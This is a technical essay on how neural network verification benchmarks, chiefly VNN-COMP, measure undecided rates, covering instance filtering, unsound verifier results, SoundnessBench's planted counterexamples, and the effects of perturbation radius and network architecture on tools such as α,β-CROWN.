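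The time limit mattered for VGGNet16. α,β-CROWN settled 15 of the 18 instances in under 30 seconds each, and the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. With ViT's limit of 100 seconds, it would presumably have left those three undecided, for an unknown rate of 16.7% instead of zero, unless its developers had found settings better suited to a short limit. With only 18 instances, each one changes the unknown rate by 5.6 percentage points.

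Proposers also remove instances they consider too easy. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT benchmark, removed images that CROWN-type bounds could prove and images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. It then drew 100 of the remaining CIFAR-10 images for each network. Suppose a network has 1,000 test images, of which 400 are easy to attack and 400 are easy to prove. The filter leaves 200, and a verifier that fails on 77 of them has an unknown rate of 38.5% on the filtered set but 7.7% on the full set. Making this correction for ViT requires the number of discarded images, which the benchmark's description does not include.

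Other benchmarks have their own filters. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed the easy proofs but kept some images with known counterexamples (about 18% of the total for CIFAR-100) to catch tools that would wrongly call them robust. The proposers of ml4acopf, which covers electrical power networks, adjusted the perturbations and thresholds until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded, but α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples to six of the benchmark's 69 instances. The TLLVerifyBench proposer generated properties at random, using a method that favours properties with counterexamples. ACAS Xu has no filter and uses only the ten properties published with the original networks.

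Benchmark proposers also select which networks to include. The CIFAR-100 proposers dropped two of their four 2022 networks to reduce the benchmark's complexity. The ViT networks have only two or three layers and three attention heads, far fewer than ordinary vision transformers, because their proposers expected anything bigger to be too difficult. Proposers gain little from submitting a network on which every tool will time out, so the networks that would most clearly show an effect of scale are the least likely to appear.

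The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Those seven contain 147 of the 209 instances on which α,β-CROWN failed, largely because the team had filtered out instances that its own simpler methods could handle.

Tuning, by contrast, lowers the unknown rates. Teams supply the settings for their own tools and could study the benchmarks before submitting. Developers have had four years to work on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which date from 2022. NNV's developers adapt their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. An engineer who uses one of these tools on a new network without expert help will probably see a higher unknown rate than in the competition. The organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future years.

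### Two unknown rates for the same networks

The effect of selecting instances is easiest to measure in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, because its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, published results for the full set of questions from which he drew them. He trained all six networks with a method designed to make proofs easier. Four are the CIFAR-10 classifiers compared earlier, and the other two are similar classifiers for TinyImageNet. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 runs (10,000 per network), an unknown rate of 4.99%.

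Kaulen sorted each network's images into four groups by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, and drew a fixed number from each group. Over the six networks this gave 60 instances:

| Time α,β-CROWN took in the original run | Drawn per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 cases, falsified 11 and left 22 undecided. Its unknown rate was 36.7%, more than seven times the original rate, although the tool and the networks were the same.

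Most of the increase follows from the sampling. If the groups make up shares w₁, w₂, … of a set and the verifier leaves fractions U₁, U₂, … of them undecided, the unknown rate of the whole set is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

In the original run, only the timeouts counted as unknown, so the overall unknown rate was 4.99%, the timeouts' share of all instances. Those timeouts make up 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances, so repeating the original run on the benchmark would give an unknown rate of 30%, even with the same verifier and networks.

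That accounts for at most 18 of the 22 undecided instances. α,β-CROWN must have decided at least four of the 22 in the original run, and more than four if it decided any of the 18 earlier timeouts this time. The shorter time limit is a likely reason, since the competition allowed an average of 360 seconds per instance, compared with 1,000 before, and almost a third of the benchmark's instances had needed between 100 and 1,000 seconds. A difference in hardware or settings may also have contributed.

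The original 4.99% unknown rate is a share of all 60,000 images, including those that the networks misclassify even without a perturbation, which are trivial to decide. The six networks classified 36,694 images correctly, and the unknown rate among those is 8.2%. The same six networks therefore have an unknown rate of 5%, 8% or 37%, depending on which images are counted and how long the verifier may run.

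Kaulen chose the instances by α,β-CROWN's running times, so they are harder for α,β-CROWN than instances chosen by another tool's failures would be. α,β-CROWN still did best on them, while Vibecheck left 45% undecided, NeuralSAT 66.7% and PyRAT 73.3%.

The benchmark is meant to measure progress in verification, so it would be useless if α,β-CROWN could settle most of its images in a few seconds. Because of this design, its 36.7% unknown rate, like the rates for ViT and CIFAR-100, is not a suitable estimate of how often verification fails on such networks.

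### Decided fractions without soundness

A program that prints "verified" for every instance would have an unknown rate of zero, even if some of its answers were wrong. It would also have scored full marks on four of the regular benchmarks (ViT, VGGNet16, NN4Sys and the object-detection benchmark Yolo), where no tool found a valid counterexample to any of the 484 instances. This is possible because the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must prove it, and a tool loses 150 points for a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample.

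SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, decided most instances on three benchmarks with an unsound method. It runs the network on many sample points, then uses optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds contains no violation, it may answer "verified". The true range can be wider, and the developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench, SobolBox decided every instance without a recorded error. On cGAN, which has larger networks, it decided 90.5% of the instances, close to α,β-CROWN's 95.2%, but its other two answers were wrong and the penalties reduced its score for the benchmark to zero. All three benchmarks have at most five inputs, and sampling works best when there are few inputs.

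ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, but nobody could check those proofs in this way. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, came next with 123 on ViT, its hardest benchmark, followed by Vibecheck with 111. If ACT's proofs are all correct, the best unknown rate on ViT is zero, and α,β-CROWN's 38.5% in the first table reflects a weakness that another method has already overcome.

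There are reasons to check this result before accepting it. ACT took between about 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each instance, including those that α,β-CROWN could not prove in 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN's own proofs took from just over one second to more than 70. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that a quick CROWN-type pass could prove, so ACT must either compute much tighter bounds for these networks or split them very efficiently. It showed no comparable advantage on CIFAR-100, where it decided 24.5% of the instances. Ladner and colleagues also record ten incorrect results for ACT on other benchmarks, three on ACAS Xu and seven on the sheared-digit benchmark. Their totals do not separate false proofs from counterexamples that failed validation.

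ACT's ViT proofs may still be correct. α,β-CROWN independently reached the same verdict on 123 of them, and no tool has produced a counterexample to any of the other 77. ACT's developers also describe a safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the computed bounds. But the absence of counterexamples is weak evidence, because the benchmark's designers had removed images with counterexamples that PGD could find. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

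*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case in which the verifier Marabou output "verified" for every instance of a ViT benchmark in 2023, and no participant could falsify any of them. The organisers later found the result unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. This error involved a different tool and is not direct evidence about ACT, but it shows that a perfect score on this kind of benchmark can be wrong.

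The choice also affects the ranking, because the best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others receive a proportion of that. ACT's 200 proofs therefore reduced α,β-CROWN's score on ViT to 61.5.

### Hidden counterexamples

Catching false proofs without relying on a rival tool requires knowing in advance that a counterexample exists. Zhou and colleagues build one into the network. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the allowed region, then train the network to misclassify that point while classifying the rest of the region correctly.

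These two aims conflict. Adversarial training, the standard way of making a network robust, repeatedly searches for misclassified points and trains the network to correct them, so it tends to remove the planted counterexample too. But if the network misclassifies the planted point by a wide margin, a gradient-based attack can easily find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the network to misclassify that point by a margin of only 0.01 in its output scores. They also train on the 300 most recent adversarial perturbations for each input instead of only the latest one, because they found that correcting one perturbation often undid the correction of an earlier one.

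After training, each network was attacked with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks. Only the planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find were kept, which left 206 across 26 small networks, including two vision transformers. On one of the vision transformers, the planted points lay on average 0.0007 from the nearest correctly classified input, in a region that extended 0.2 in each direction. The counterexamples therefore occupy tiny pockets, so attacks miss them. The set also includes ordinary instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't pass by making their tools avoid the answer "verified".

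Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested gave false proofs:

- On a network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages, α,β-CROWN "proved" all nine instances with planted counterexamples when it split neurons, and six of the nine when it split the input region.
- NeuralSAT made the same errors on this network, with nine false proofs when splitting neurons and three when splitting inputs.
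- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of the 20 such instances on the two vision transformers, and all ten on a network with a smooth activation function called tanh.

PyRAT gave no false proofs, although it couldn't read the vision transformers.

The first two failures came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used to compute their bounds. The library assumed that the patches in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps, and it returned invalid bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Anyone comparing the two tools would have seen them agree and might have taken this as confirmation. Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence when they share code, and in 2026 SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both built on auto_LiRPA.

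A verifier that passes this kind of test may still be unsound, since a bug may affect only operations or network sizes that the test leaves out. Such a test is still the obvious next step for ACT. Zhou and colleagues did not include ACT among the four verifiers, and its team did not enter it in the competition's own SoundnessBench benchmark in 2026. Running ACT on the two vision transformers with planted counterexamples would take little time, and even one "verified" result on a planted instance would reveal a bug.

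The competition's version has changed since its first appearance. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance in 2025 had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version, with 60 instances on two networks, appears to mix instances that have counterexamples with instances that can be proved, since five tools each proved 14 and no result contradicted those proofs. α,β-CROWN correctly decided the most instances, with 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples, but its remaining answer was the wrong one mentioned at the start of this section. Vibecheck decided 53, all correctly. The 150-point penalty for α,β-CROWN's error put Vibecheck first, with 530 points to 440. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, which reduced its score for the benchmark to zero.

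### Counterexamples at the edge

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but because of rounding, a point that barely violates a property on one computer may satisfy it on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers had found such cases in the 2025 competition. The organisers decided to publish two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

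Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a fixed tolerance of satisfying the constraints. This creates a logical problem as well as a numerical one, because a property that holds as written may fail once its constraints are loosened. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample that is valid only for the loosened version.

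Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie inside the allowed region, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment and compare the outputs with the property. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and the organisers can use it to penalise any tool that reported the property as proved. If the outputs miss a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not use it against other tools.

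Suppose a tool returns a photograph for which it calculates that "cat" scores 0.00001 higher than "dog". When the organisers run the network, "dog" scores 0.00003 higher. The tool keeps its ten points because rounding could explain the difference, and a rival tool that reported a proof that the photograph was robust also keeps its ten points.

In an extended-track benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances and falsified the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified 17. Vibecheck and PyRAT must therefore each have falsified at least one instance that α,β-CROWN proved, yet no tool received a penalty. These conflicting results seem to come from a counterexample that was accepted only within the tolerance.

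## Perturbation radius and input dimension

The competition benchmarks differ in their properties as well as their networks. Both the radius ε and the number of input coordinates that can change affect the unknown rate, even if the network stays the same.

They do so partly through the same mechanism. Take a neuron in the first layer whose input is z₀ on the original image, and let wᵢ be its weight on coordinate i. If every coordinate in a set S can change by up to ε, the neuron's input can lie anywhere from

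z₀ − ε Σ(i in S) |wᵢ|  to  z₀ + ε Σ(i in S) |wᵢ|.

The neuron is unstable if this range crosses zero. Suppose z₀ is 0.1 and the neuron has 27 input coordinates (a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours), each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If all 27 can change, the range extends 1.35ε in each direction, so the neuron becomes unstable once ε passes about 0.074, or 19/255. If only one can change, the neuron stays stable even at ε = 1. Raising the radius or letting more coordinates change makes more neurons unstable. It also widens the ranges of neurons that were already unstable, which loosens their relaxations.

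### The unknown rate as a function of the radius

A larger radius makes proofs harder but counterexamples easier to find. For a correctly classified input, let r_v be the largest radius at which the verifier proves robustness and r_a the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds. With a sound verifier, r_v is below r_a. The instance is verified up to r_v, falsified from r_a upwards and undecided in between.

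At radius ε, the verifier has no proof for the inputs with r_v < ε. Some of these have counterexamples, namely those with r_a ≤ ε. Subtracting them leaves the unknown rate:

U(ε) = P(r_v < ε) − P(r_a ≤ ε),

where P is the share of inputs that satisfy the condition. Take five inputs with r_v = 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and r_a = 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.

| Radius ε | Inputs without a proof | Inputs with a counterexample | Unknown rate |
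|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

As the perturbation radius grows, the undecided rate rises when proofs fail and falls when attacks begin to succeed. The rate can peak more than once. If half the inputs were undecided only between radii 1 and 2, and the other half only between 5 and 6, the rate would reach 50% in each range and be zero between them.

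A hypothetical second network is twice as robust on every input, with each r_v and r_a doubled. At a radius of 1.5, its unknown rate is 0% and the first network's is 20%. At 5.5, both rates are 60%. At 7.5, the second network's rate is 100% and the first's is 20%. The verifier proves the same fraction of r_a for each input in both networks, but the second looks easier to verify, equally hard or much harder depending on the radius, so networks can't be ranked by their unknown rates at a single radius.

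The area under the curve is the average of r_a − r_v, which is 3.8 for the first network and 7.6 for the second. This measure uses every radius, but it still gives the second network a worse score for being more robust. The ratio r_v/r_a doesn't have that problem because it stays the same when both radii double.

An input stops being robust at a radius between r_v and r_a, often called its critical ε. A better verifier raises r_v towards this radius, and a better attack lowers r_a towards it. Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied how critical ε is distributed across inputs, using networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR photographs and German traffic signs. Measuring each critical ε takes several verification runs to narrow down the radius. The researchers found that complete verification required so much computation on some of the CIFAR and traffic-sign networks that it limited the precision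 of their distributions.

Bosman and colleagues also found that adversarial training significantly improved the distributions in most cases. An adversarially trained network and an ordinary one compared at a single radius are therefore likely to be at different points on their curves, as in the example above.

### Traffic signs at five radii

The traffic-sign benchmark from the 2026 competition shows part of such a curve for fixed networks. It tests three images on each of three networks at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. That gives nine instances at each radius and 45 in all. α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of them, and no tool proved any.

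Ladner and colleagues publish a result for every instance but don't label the results by radius. The figures below depend on the assumption that each block of five consecutive results covers one image, in order of increasing radius.

| Radius | Instances | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Undecided by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

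The results fit well with the assumption that each box contains the one before it. Within each block, once either tool finds a counterexample, it also finds one in every later row, and α,β-CROWN's search times never increase from one row to the next.

If the assumption is right, α,β-CROWN's overall unknown rate of 20% is the average of 89% at radius 1, 11% at radius 3 and 0% at the other three radii. The proposers could have made the benchmark look almost impossible or completely solved by choosing different radii. The comparison between tools also depends on the radius. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck are nearly level at radius 1, but at radius 5 Vibecheck leaves five instances undecided and α,β-CROWN leaves none.

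Only the falling part of the curve is visible. No tool proved robustness even at radius 1, so r_v is below 1 for all nine images, and the rate must rise somewhere between 0 and 1. The fall reflects how well the attacks work, not how well the tools compute bounds. α,β-CROWN found most of its counterexamples within six seconds, but two took 246 and 316 seconds. Each of these was at the smallest radius where α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for that image, so a shorter time limit would have moved the fall to the right.

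PyRAT's results show that the formula simplifies how attacks behave. PyRAT found only one counterexample in this benchmark, apparently at radius 10, and found none for the same image at radius 15. The counterexample also lies inside the larger box, so the property is false there too. An attack starts over in each box, so it can miss a point it found in a smaller one. Anyone measuring a full curve should therefore carry counterexamples over to larger radii and proofs over to smaller ones.

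### Different networks at different radii

Papers on certified training also report results at several radii, but they often train a new network for each one, as with the certified CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier. For those of ordinary width, the undecided share was 6.58% at ε = 2/255 and 1.34% at ε = 8/255. Because these figures come from different networks, they do not show that verification becomes easier as the radius grows.

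However, the two figures come from different networks, each trained for the radius at which it was tested. The network for 8/255 learned to keep its guaranteed bounds tight over a much larger box. Its standard accuracy is also much lower, at 57.19% compared with 83.54%. Lower accuracy leaves fewer images to verify, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Among correctly classified images, the undecided share is still 7.9% at 2/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. Measuring the effect of radius on either network would require testing that network at both radii.

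Running the existing ViT benchmark instances at several radii would not give the curve for the networks' ordinary test images, because the filter described earlier was applied at a single radius, 1/255. The benchmark includes only images for which 1/255 lies between r_v and r_a for the simple bounding method and the attack used in the filter. At another radius, the same filter would keep different images.

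### Splitting the input region

The number of coordinates that can change also determines whether a verifier can usefully split the input region. Halving each of n free coordinates once gives 2ⁿ smaller boxes, which is 32 for five coordinates but about 10^925 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image. A tool doesn't have to halve every coordinate, but when there are thousands, each cut usually removes only a small part of the uncertainty.

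Adding neurons doesn't add input dimensions to split, so the number of neurons doesn't appear in this count. But a larger network takes longer to bound on each box, and it may need more boxes if its output bends more sharply.

Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the input plane. N lines divide a plane into at most

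1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions, and within each region every neuron keeps the same state. For 64 neurons this gives 2,081 regions, although 64 independent switches would have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. With a fixed number of inputs n, the count grows roughly as Nⁿ, which is polynomial in the number of neurons. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2^N combinations can occur.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes FastBATLLNN, a verifier that works only on two-level lattice networks, which combine a set of linear functions by taking minima and then a maximum. FastBATLLNN turns the property into a problem of listing the regions formed by intersecting hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of lines. For a fixed input dimension, its running time is polynomial in the number of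 neurons. The paper also describes MN-BaB, a general tool that offered input splitting as one of several modes. Its developers chose the mode for each benchmark by hand.

TLLVerifyBench contains lattice networks with two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. The networks use between 8 and 64 linear functions and have 17,000 to 67 million parameters, many of them zeros. The property to verify is that the single output stays above or below a given number. In 2026, four general-purpose verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT) decided all 32 instances, proving 20 and finding counterexamples for 12. Vibecheck's proofs took between 1.9 and 34.7 seconds, a range of about 18-fold, while the parameter counts differ by a factor of nearly 4,000.

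Tools can leave properties undecided even when a network has only two inputs. The tool n2v found all 12 counterexamples but proved none of the other 20 properties, and NNV proved eight. The networks can be verified, but a tool needs suitable bounds and a good way of splitting.

The best tools also decided every instance of three other benchmarks with few inputs, even when the region was large. ACAS Xu has five inputs. The cersyve benchmark checks safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, and its properties cover the whole bounded state space instead of a small box around one example. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT decided all 12 of its instances. In the benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, which seven tools decided completely, the robustness properties let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%.

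### Reducing the number of inputs

The designer of a property can sometimes reduce its input dimension. LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers placed an image generator in front of the controller and verified the two as one network. The combined network has four inputs instead of one for every pixel: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It has more layers than the controller alone, but α,β-CROWN decided all 60 instances. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so its practical value depends on how well those match real camera images.

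In MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor photographs, the camera either moves along one axis or rotates about another, so the underlying change is one-dimensional. But the benchmark gives the verifier separate lower and upper bounds for each of 5,376 pixel coordinates. The resulting box contains every image the camera's movement can produce, along with many it can't, such as one where neighbouring pixels change as if the camera had moved in opposite directions.

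A proof over this box is still valid for the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could not produce. The box also makes proofs harder than they need to be. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and falsified six, but the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. The benchmark's 1% unknown rate is therefore weak evidence of how the verifier would perform if the camera moved by a few centimetres.

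### What VGGNet16's properties allow to change

The number of free coordinates can be much smaller than the number of inputs. VGGNet16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 coordinates. Its 18 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 coordinates, and the benchmark's proposer chose the pixels at random.

When only one pixel can change, most of the network's size has little effect in the first layer. This layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 9 positions per filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs. The affected area grows in later layers, but the input region still has at most three free coordinates, one for each colour. A verifier could split this region in the same way as a lattice network's input square.

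α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, so it must have succeeded on at least one that lets every coordinate change. That doesn't show it can prove robustness for this network at the radii common in research on smaller image classifiers. With a small enough radius, nearly all neurons are stable and even a network with 138 million parameters behaves almost like a single linear formula over the box. Ladner and colleagues don't give the radius or the number of changed pixels for each instance, so their results don't show how large a region the verifier covered.

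The running times suggest that most of the instances were easy. Nine of α,β-CROWN's proofs took between 9.1 and 9.4 seconds, as we would expect if the tool spent most of that time loading the network and computing bounds once. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same 15 properties that α,β-CROWN had settled quickly, taking at most a little over a minute on each. Neither proved any of the three that took α,β-CROWN longer, and Vibecheck proved one of them. Those three may have larger radii or more free coordinates, but separating the two effects would require instances that differ in only one of the two.

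## Architecture and activation functions

α,β-CROWN decided every VGGNet16 instance but left more than a third of the instances undecided for vision transformers, which are much smaller. Small perturbed regions may partly explain this difference, but the two kinds of network also perform different operations. VGGNet16 uses ReLUs and max-pooling, which are piecewise linear, so a verifier can remove a ReLU's relaxation error with one split. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, take exponentials and divide. These functions are curved, so some error remains however many times a verifier splits them.

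### Splitting a product

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text or patches of an image. An attention layer gives each token three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs weighted averages of the values. An ordinary layer is linear because it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas both factors in attention's multiplications change with the input.

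Suppose x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y lies in [l₂, u₂]. Neither x − l₁ nor y − l₂ can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives the first of the four McCormick bounds, and the other ends of the ranges give the rest:

- xy ≥ l₁y + l₂x − l₁l₂
- xy ≥ u₁y + u₂x − u₁u₂
- xy ≤ u₁y + l₂x − u₁l₂
- xy ≤ l₁y + u₂x − l₁u₂

If x and y both range from −1 to 1, these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting x at 0 halves the largest error. On the half where x is positive, the worst point is x = 0.5, y = 0, where the bounds allow −0.5 to 0.5. The largest error is always a quarter of the box's area, so cutting the original box into N equal pieces reduces it to 1/N. Getting within 0.01 therefore takes 100 pieces for a single product. By contrast, a ReLU on [−1, 1] starts with an error of 0.5, and one split at 0 removes it.

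A proof doesn't always need such precision. For example, x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3 holds for x between 0 and 1 because the true maximum is 0.25, but the McCormick upper bound is 0.5. Splitting the interval at x = 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.25 on both halves, which proves the property. A curved operation leaves a case undecided only if its remaining error is larger than the property's margin.

Softmax has a similar problem. With two tokens whose scores each range from −1 to 1, a token's weight can be at most e/(e + e⁻¹), or about 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets an upper bound of e/(2e⁻¹), or about 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. This happens because it uses a high score for the token in the numerator and a low score for the same token in the denominator.

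If one score varies while the others stay fixed, the softmax-weighted average of fixed values moves in only one direction, so its exact minimum and maximum occur where every score is at one end of its range. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact softmax optimisation to tighten transformer verification. This improves one step of the calculation, but the verifier still has to carry the resulting bounds through the products and later layers.

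### Branching on curved functions

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, the method α,β-CROWN uses to split nonlinear operations. When linear bounds alone don't prove the property, GenBaB picks a neuron that feeds one of these operations and cuts the neuron's range in two.

The only sensible place to split a ReLU's input range is 0, but the best place for a sine or a product depends on the range, and the midpoint is often a poor choice. GenBaB therefore builds a table in advance that lists, for many possible ranges, the split point that leaves the least area between the upper and lower linear bounds. Building the table took between 49 and 112 seconds for simple activation functions and 746 seconds for vision transformers, but it only has to be done once per network.

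GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. Computing the real bound for every candidate would take too long, so it saves linear bounds from its first pass and uses them to estimate the benefit of splitting each one.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a radius of ε = 1/255 both to train them against attacks and to verify them. They removed images that plain CROWN could prove or PGD could attack, kept at most 100 for each network and allowed 300 seconds per image. The table gives the number proved out of 100. A 4×100 network has four layers of 100 neurons. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and an LSTM is a recurrent network that reads its input in steps and multiplies its internal signals together.

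| Network | Without branching | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4×500 | 16 | 24 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden neurons | 16 | 20 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 9 | 14 |

Widening the layers from 100 to 500 neurons more than halved the number of proofs for all three activation functions, with the same training method, radius and time limit. The comparison isn't perfect, because the filter left different images for each network. Depth had a less consistent effect. Going from four layers of 100 neurons to six reduced the number of proofs from 49 to 10 for tanh networks but raised it from 58 to 64 for sigmoid networks.

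The operations a network uses also matter. The LSTM with 64 hidden neurons yielded fewer proofs than any of the networks with 500 neurons per layer, and branching helped it little. This is consistent with products being hard to bound tightly, but an LSTM also repeats its calculation at each step, so errors can accumulate.

The sine result shows that the number of instances proved can depend heavily on the tool. On the 4×100 sine network, GenBaB proved only 9 instances when it used an older rule for choosing neurons and always cut ranges in the middle. The new rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and better cuts raised it to 60. The network and the linear bounding method stayed the same.

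### Which splits help a transformer

Vision transformers contain ReLUs too, in the ordinary layers that follow each attention step. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran a version that split only ReLUs. Comparing it with the full method shows how much the ability to split products, exponentials and divisions added:

| Layers, heads | Instances | Without branching | ReLU splits only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
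| 1, 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Branching raised the proved share from 7% to 81%, but splitting only ReLUs produced 213 of the 220 extra proofs, so better handling of attention can explain little of the gain.

The small remaining gain may mean that the attention operations contribute little of the error in these networks, or that they contribute a lot but splitting removes it too slowly to help within 300 seconds. The 58 unproved instances are consistent with both explanations. Measuring how much each operation contributes to the final bound's error on those instances would help distinguish the two explanations.

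### The ViT benchmark

The competition's ViT benchmark grew out of this work, and its two networks are similarly small. One divides each 32 × 32 image into four patches and has two layers, while the other uses sixteen patches and three layers. Each layer has three heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. A head that compares every patch with itself and all the others computes 16 scores in the first network and 256 in the second.

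The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, which transformers usually use, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, which adds squares, a square root and a division. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear. The proposers trained both networks mainly against PGD attacks, the first at 2/255 and the second at 1/255, and slightly encouraged tight interval bounds when training the second. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed images correctly.

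At the benchmark's radius of 1/255, with 100 seconds per instance, Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 200 images that survived the filter against easy attacks and easy proofs:

| Tool | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5% |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5% |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5% |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0% |

ACT's unconfirmed claim to have proved all 200 is left out.

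CIFAR-100 is the competition's closest match to the ViT benchmark, with the same proposers, average time limit and input size, and a similar filter. Its networks use ReLUs and have more than 30 times as many parameters as the ViT transformers, yet α,β-CROWN left 24.0% of the unfalsified CIFAR-100 instances undecided, compared with 38.5% for ViT.

This supports the view that a network's operations can matter more than its size, but training could explain some of the difference. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN bounds, which tends to make a network easy for CROWN-type verifiers to analyze. The transformers had little or no such training.

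Attention does not always lead to a high unknown rate. The cGAN benchmark includes vision transformers among its image generators, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances. Those networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead of working through the attention operations one by one.

### Sines and cosines in a power network

The ml4acopf benchmark is a harder test of curved functions. Its networks have up to 680,000 parameters and between 22 and 402 inputs. The first part of each network is a ReLU network that takes electricity demand and predicts how to run a power grid. The second part uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to calculate how far that plan violates the grid's physical and operating limits. The property to verify is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance.

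α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 instances, or 98.6%, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Vibecheck decided 95.7%, NeuralSAT 69.6% and PyRAT 58.0%. The curved functions clearly don't prevent proofs here, but handling them well still separates the tools.

Branching accounts for some of this success. On the benchmark's 2023 version, Shi and colleagues found a counterexample to one of the 23 instances and proved the other 22 with GenBaB, compared with 16 without branching. As with the transformers, most of the gain came from splitting ReLUs. Splitting only ReLUs gave 21 proofs with GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons and 18 with an older rule.

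The benchmark's design probably helps too. The trigonometric functions come after the ReLU network and evaluate its predictions, so their errors don't pass through many more layers, as errors do in a deep transformer. The average time limit is 600 seconds, six times the limit for ViT. The proposers also chose the perturbations and tolerances, and a property with a generous tolerance can be verified even with loose bounds.

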